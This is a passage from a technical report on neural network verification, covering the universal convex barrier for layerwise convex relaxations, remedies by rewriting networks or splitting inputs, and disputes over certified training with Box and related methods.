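The first inequality gives max(x, y) = c + b ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. The triangle's chord, c ≤ (a + 1)/2, is the average of the two inequalities. Only one ReLU is unstable here, so grouping unstable ReLUs with each other, as the first multi-neuron method did, would change nothing. The improvement comes from including b, whose ReLU is stable.

The same holds for every network with one hidden layer. The layerwise construction returns the convex hull of the ReLU layer's graph, and the affine output has the same minimum and maximum on this hull as on the graph, so the output bounds are precise. Every piecewise-linear function of one variable is computed by some network with one hidden layer, which explains the row of "yes" entries in the table.

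### The universal convex barrier

With two hidden layers, even the layerwise construction can fail. Mao and colleagues study its strongest version, in which every layer's transformer returns the exact convex hull of the layer's graph. In this report's terms, this is the best polyhedral transformer for each layer in the assignment reading.

Their example has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and a first hidden layer with the neurons

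u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| with four more ReLUs.

The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two segments along the axes, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). On the triangle, the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, whose minimum is 1. On the segments, one of the two neurons is 0, so the output is again at least 1. The network's true minimum is therefore 1.

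The convex hull of these pairs is the larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains the point (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the output would be 0. The analysis therefore returns a lower bound of 0 and cannot prove, for example, that the output is always above 0.5.

Later layers can't remove the spurious point (1, 1), because their constraints have to be sound for every point in the shape they receive. This loss is usual when composing best transformers, but here the error has no limit. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 increases the error from 1 to 1,000. Mao and colleagues also construct networks whose computed output interval is arbitrarily many times longer than the true one.

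Treating several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the barrier either. Suppose an analysis computes the exact convex hull for any r consecutive layers. We can separate the two halves of the example with r or more layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. No group of r consecutive layers then contains layers from both halves, and the point (1, 1) reappears. The same construction works if r grows with the depth of the network, for instance to 99% of all layers. Only an analysis that treats all layers as one block always gives the true bounds. Mao and colleagues therefore propose the name "universal convex barrier". They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh, and checked all their proofs in the proof language Lean.

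The universal barrier shows that every analysis of this kind is inexact on some networks. The theorem about max shows that the triangle analysis is inexact on every network that computes max. The universal barrier does not imply that every analysis has such a function.

### Rewriting the network

One remedy is to replace a network with an equivalent one that is easier to analyse. Mao and colleagues prove that this always works for the layerwise construction on a fixed input set X. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the output y on X. They add a final stage that computes

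z = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every value between m and n unchanged, so the new network agrees with the old one on X. For every real y, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m. These bounds are linear inequalities, so they also hold on the convex hull, and the analysis returns exactly [m, n].

The construction needs the true bounds in advance, so it is useless as a way to find them, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. They present it instead as evidence of expressive power that single-neuron analyses lack. But Box can do the same if we build the final stage from nested ReLUs:

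z = n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m)).

This also leaves values between m and n unchanged. For any interval Box computes for y, the inner ReLU's output is at least 0, so the outer ReLU's output lies between 0 and n − m, and z lies in [m, n]. So for a fixed input set, every analysis considered here can be precise on a suitably rewritten network.

The triangle and the layerwise construction differ mainly when one network has to work for every input box. For max(x, y), the layerwise construction allows such a network, because one hidden layer is enough, but the triangle does not. The rewriting theorem does not show that the layerwise construction allows one for every piecewise-linear function of several inputs.

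### Splitting the input set

The other remedy is to keep the network and divide the input set. Mao and colleagues prove that the layerwise construction gives the true bounds if we cut the input set into convex pieces whose images stay convex from layer to layer. The construction then adds no spurious points, because each image is its own convex hull.

In their example, three pieces are enough:

- inputs for which neither ReLU in the first layer has a negative input, whose image is the small triangle
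- inputs for which the second ReLU returns 0, whose image is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0)
- inputs for which the first ReLU returns 0, whose image is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2)

The analysis finds the minimum, 1, on each piece. A branch-and-bound verifier that splits until every ReLU input has a fixed sign would produce six pieces.

The difference can be much larger. A network that computes the maximum of d numbers by comparing them one at a time has 2^(d−1) possible ReLU sign patterns. A single-neuron analysis may have to check all of them to guarantee exact bounds, while the layerwise construction needs no splitting on [0, 1]^d. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the layerwise construction needs no more pieces than a single-neuron analysis.

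This comparison favours the layerwise construction in two ways. It assumes that the single-neuron verifier stops only when every ReLU is stable, whereas a real verifier stops as soon as it proves the property. It also counts pieces rather than running time, and computing the convex hull of a large layer can take exponential time. Practical verifiers compromise by using small groups of neurons. Mao and colleagues cite experiments in which adding multi-neuron constraints before branch and bound improved overall performance.

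### Consequences for training

Certified training chooses a network's weights so that a verifier can prove properties of the network, for example by minimising the worst loss that the verifier's output bounds allow. Since the precision of the analysis depends on which network encodes a function, these theorems help show what certified training could achieve. Researchers disagree about whether the theorems also explain the disappointing results of certified training.

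In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, compared with more than 95% ordinary accuracy for standard networks. They argued that the limits of Box explain this gap. Two years earlier, Baader and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the approximation theorem. They reasoned that if a good network exists, there is another network of nearly the same accuracy that Box can verify, so a failure to find it must mean that the chosen architecture is too small or the training algorithm is not good enough.

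The impossibility theorem is weak evidence for the first view. It rules out proving robustness at all radii up to the decision boundary, whereas a benchmark tests only one fixed radius. The two accuracies are also hard to compare, because a network with 95% ordinary accuracy may not be robust at all. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the 2019 paper reports a certified accuracy of 32% for a Box-trained network, while the best networks withstood known attacks on just over 50% of images. The gap between these two figures is a better measure of the accuracy lost by requiring proofs. But the approximation theorem is of little practical use, since its networks are far too large to build.

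A second dispute is whether training with tighter analyses gives better networks. In practice, Box has usually given better results, although tighter analyses can express more functions precisely and so should have the advantage. Baader and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and others that training works well only if the loss changes continuously with the weights and is not too sensitive to them, and that only Box among the common relaxations has both properties. They suggest that tighter relaxations could still outperform Box if these optimisation problems were solved. Singh and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their monograph, where imprecise verifiers constrain the network too much and precise ones make the training problem too complicated.

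The evidence from 2026 does not settle this. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes Box as the method of choice for training, because it is easy to optimise, and tighter analyses as preferable for verifying the finished network. It also notes recent work that tries to make tighter relaxations easier to train with.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares four training methods that all rely on Box. It searches over many settings for each method and keeps those with the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, rather than reporting a single result. The ranking depends on how much ordinary accuracy one is willing to give up. Plain Box training and CROWN-IBP, which combines Box with linear bounds, gave the strongest guarantees among networks with high ordinary accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP,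 newer methods that combine Box bounds with adversarial attacks, did better where certified accuracy was high.

Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, since these can be precise for functions such as max that no single-neuron relaxation can analyse precisely. Researchers already use multi-neuron relaxations to verify trained networks, but not yet for training. Training would have to recompute the bounds at every step, and the optimisation difficulties that already affect the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations might well be worse.
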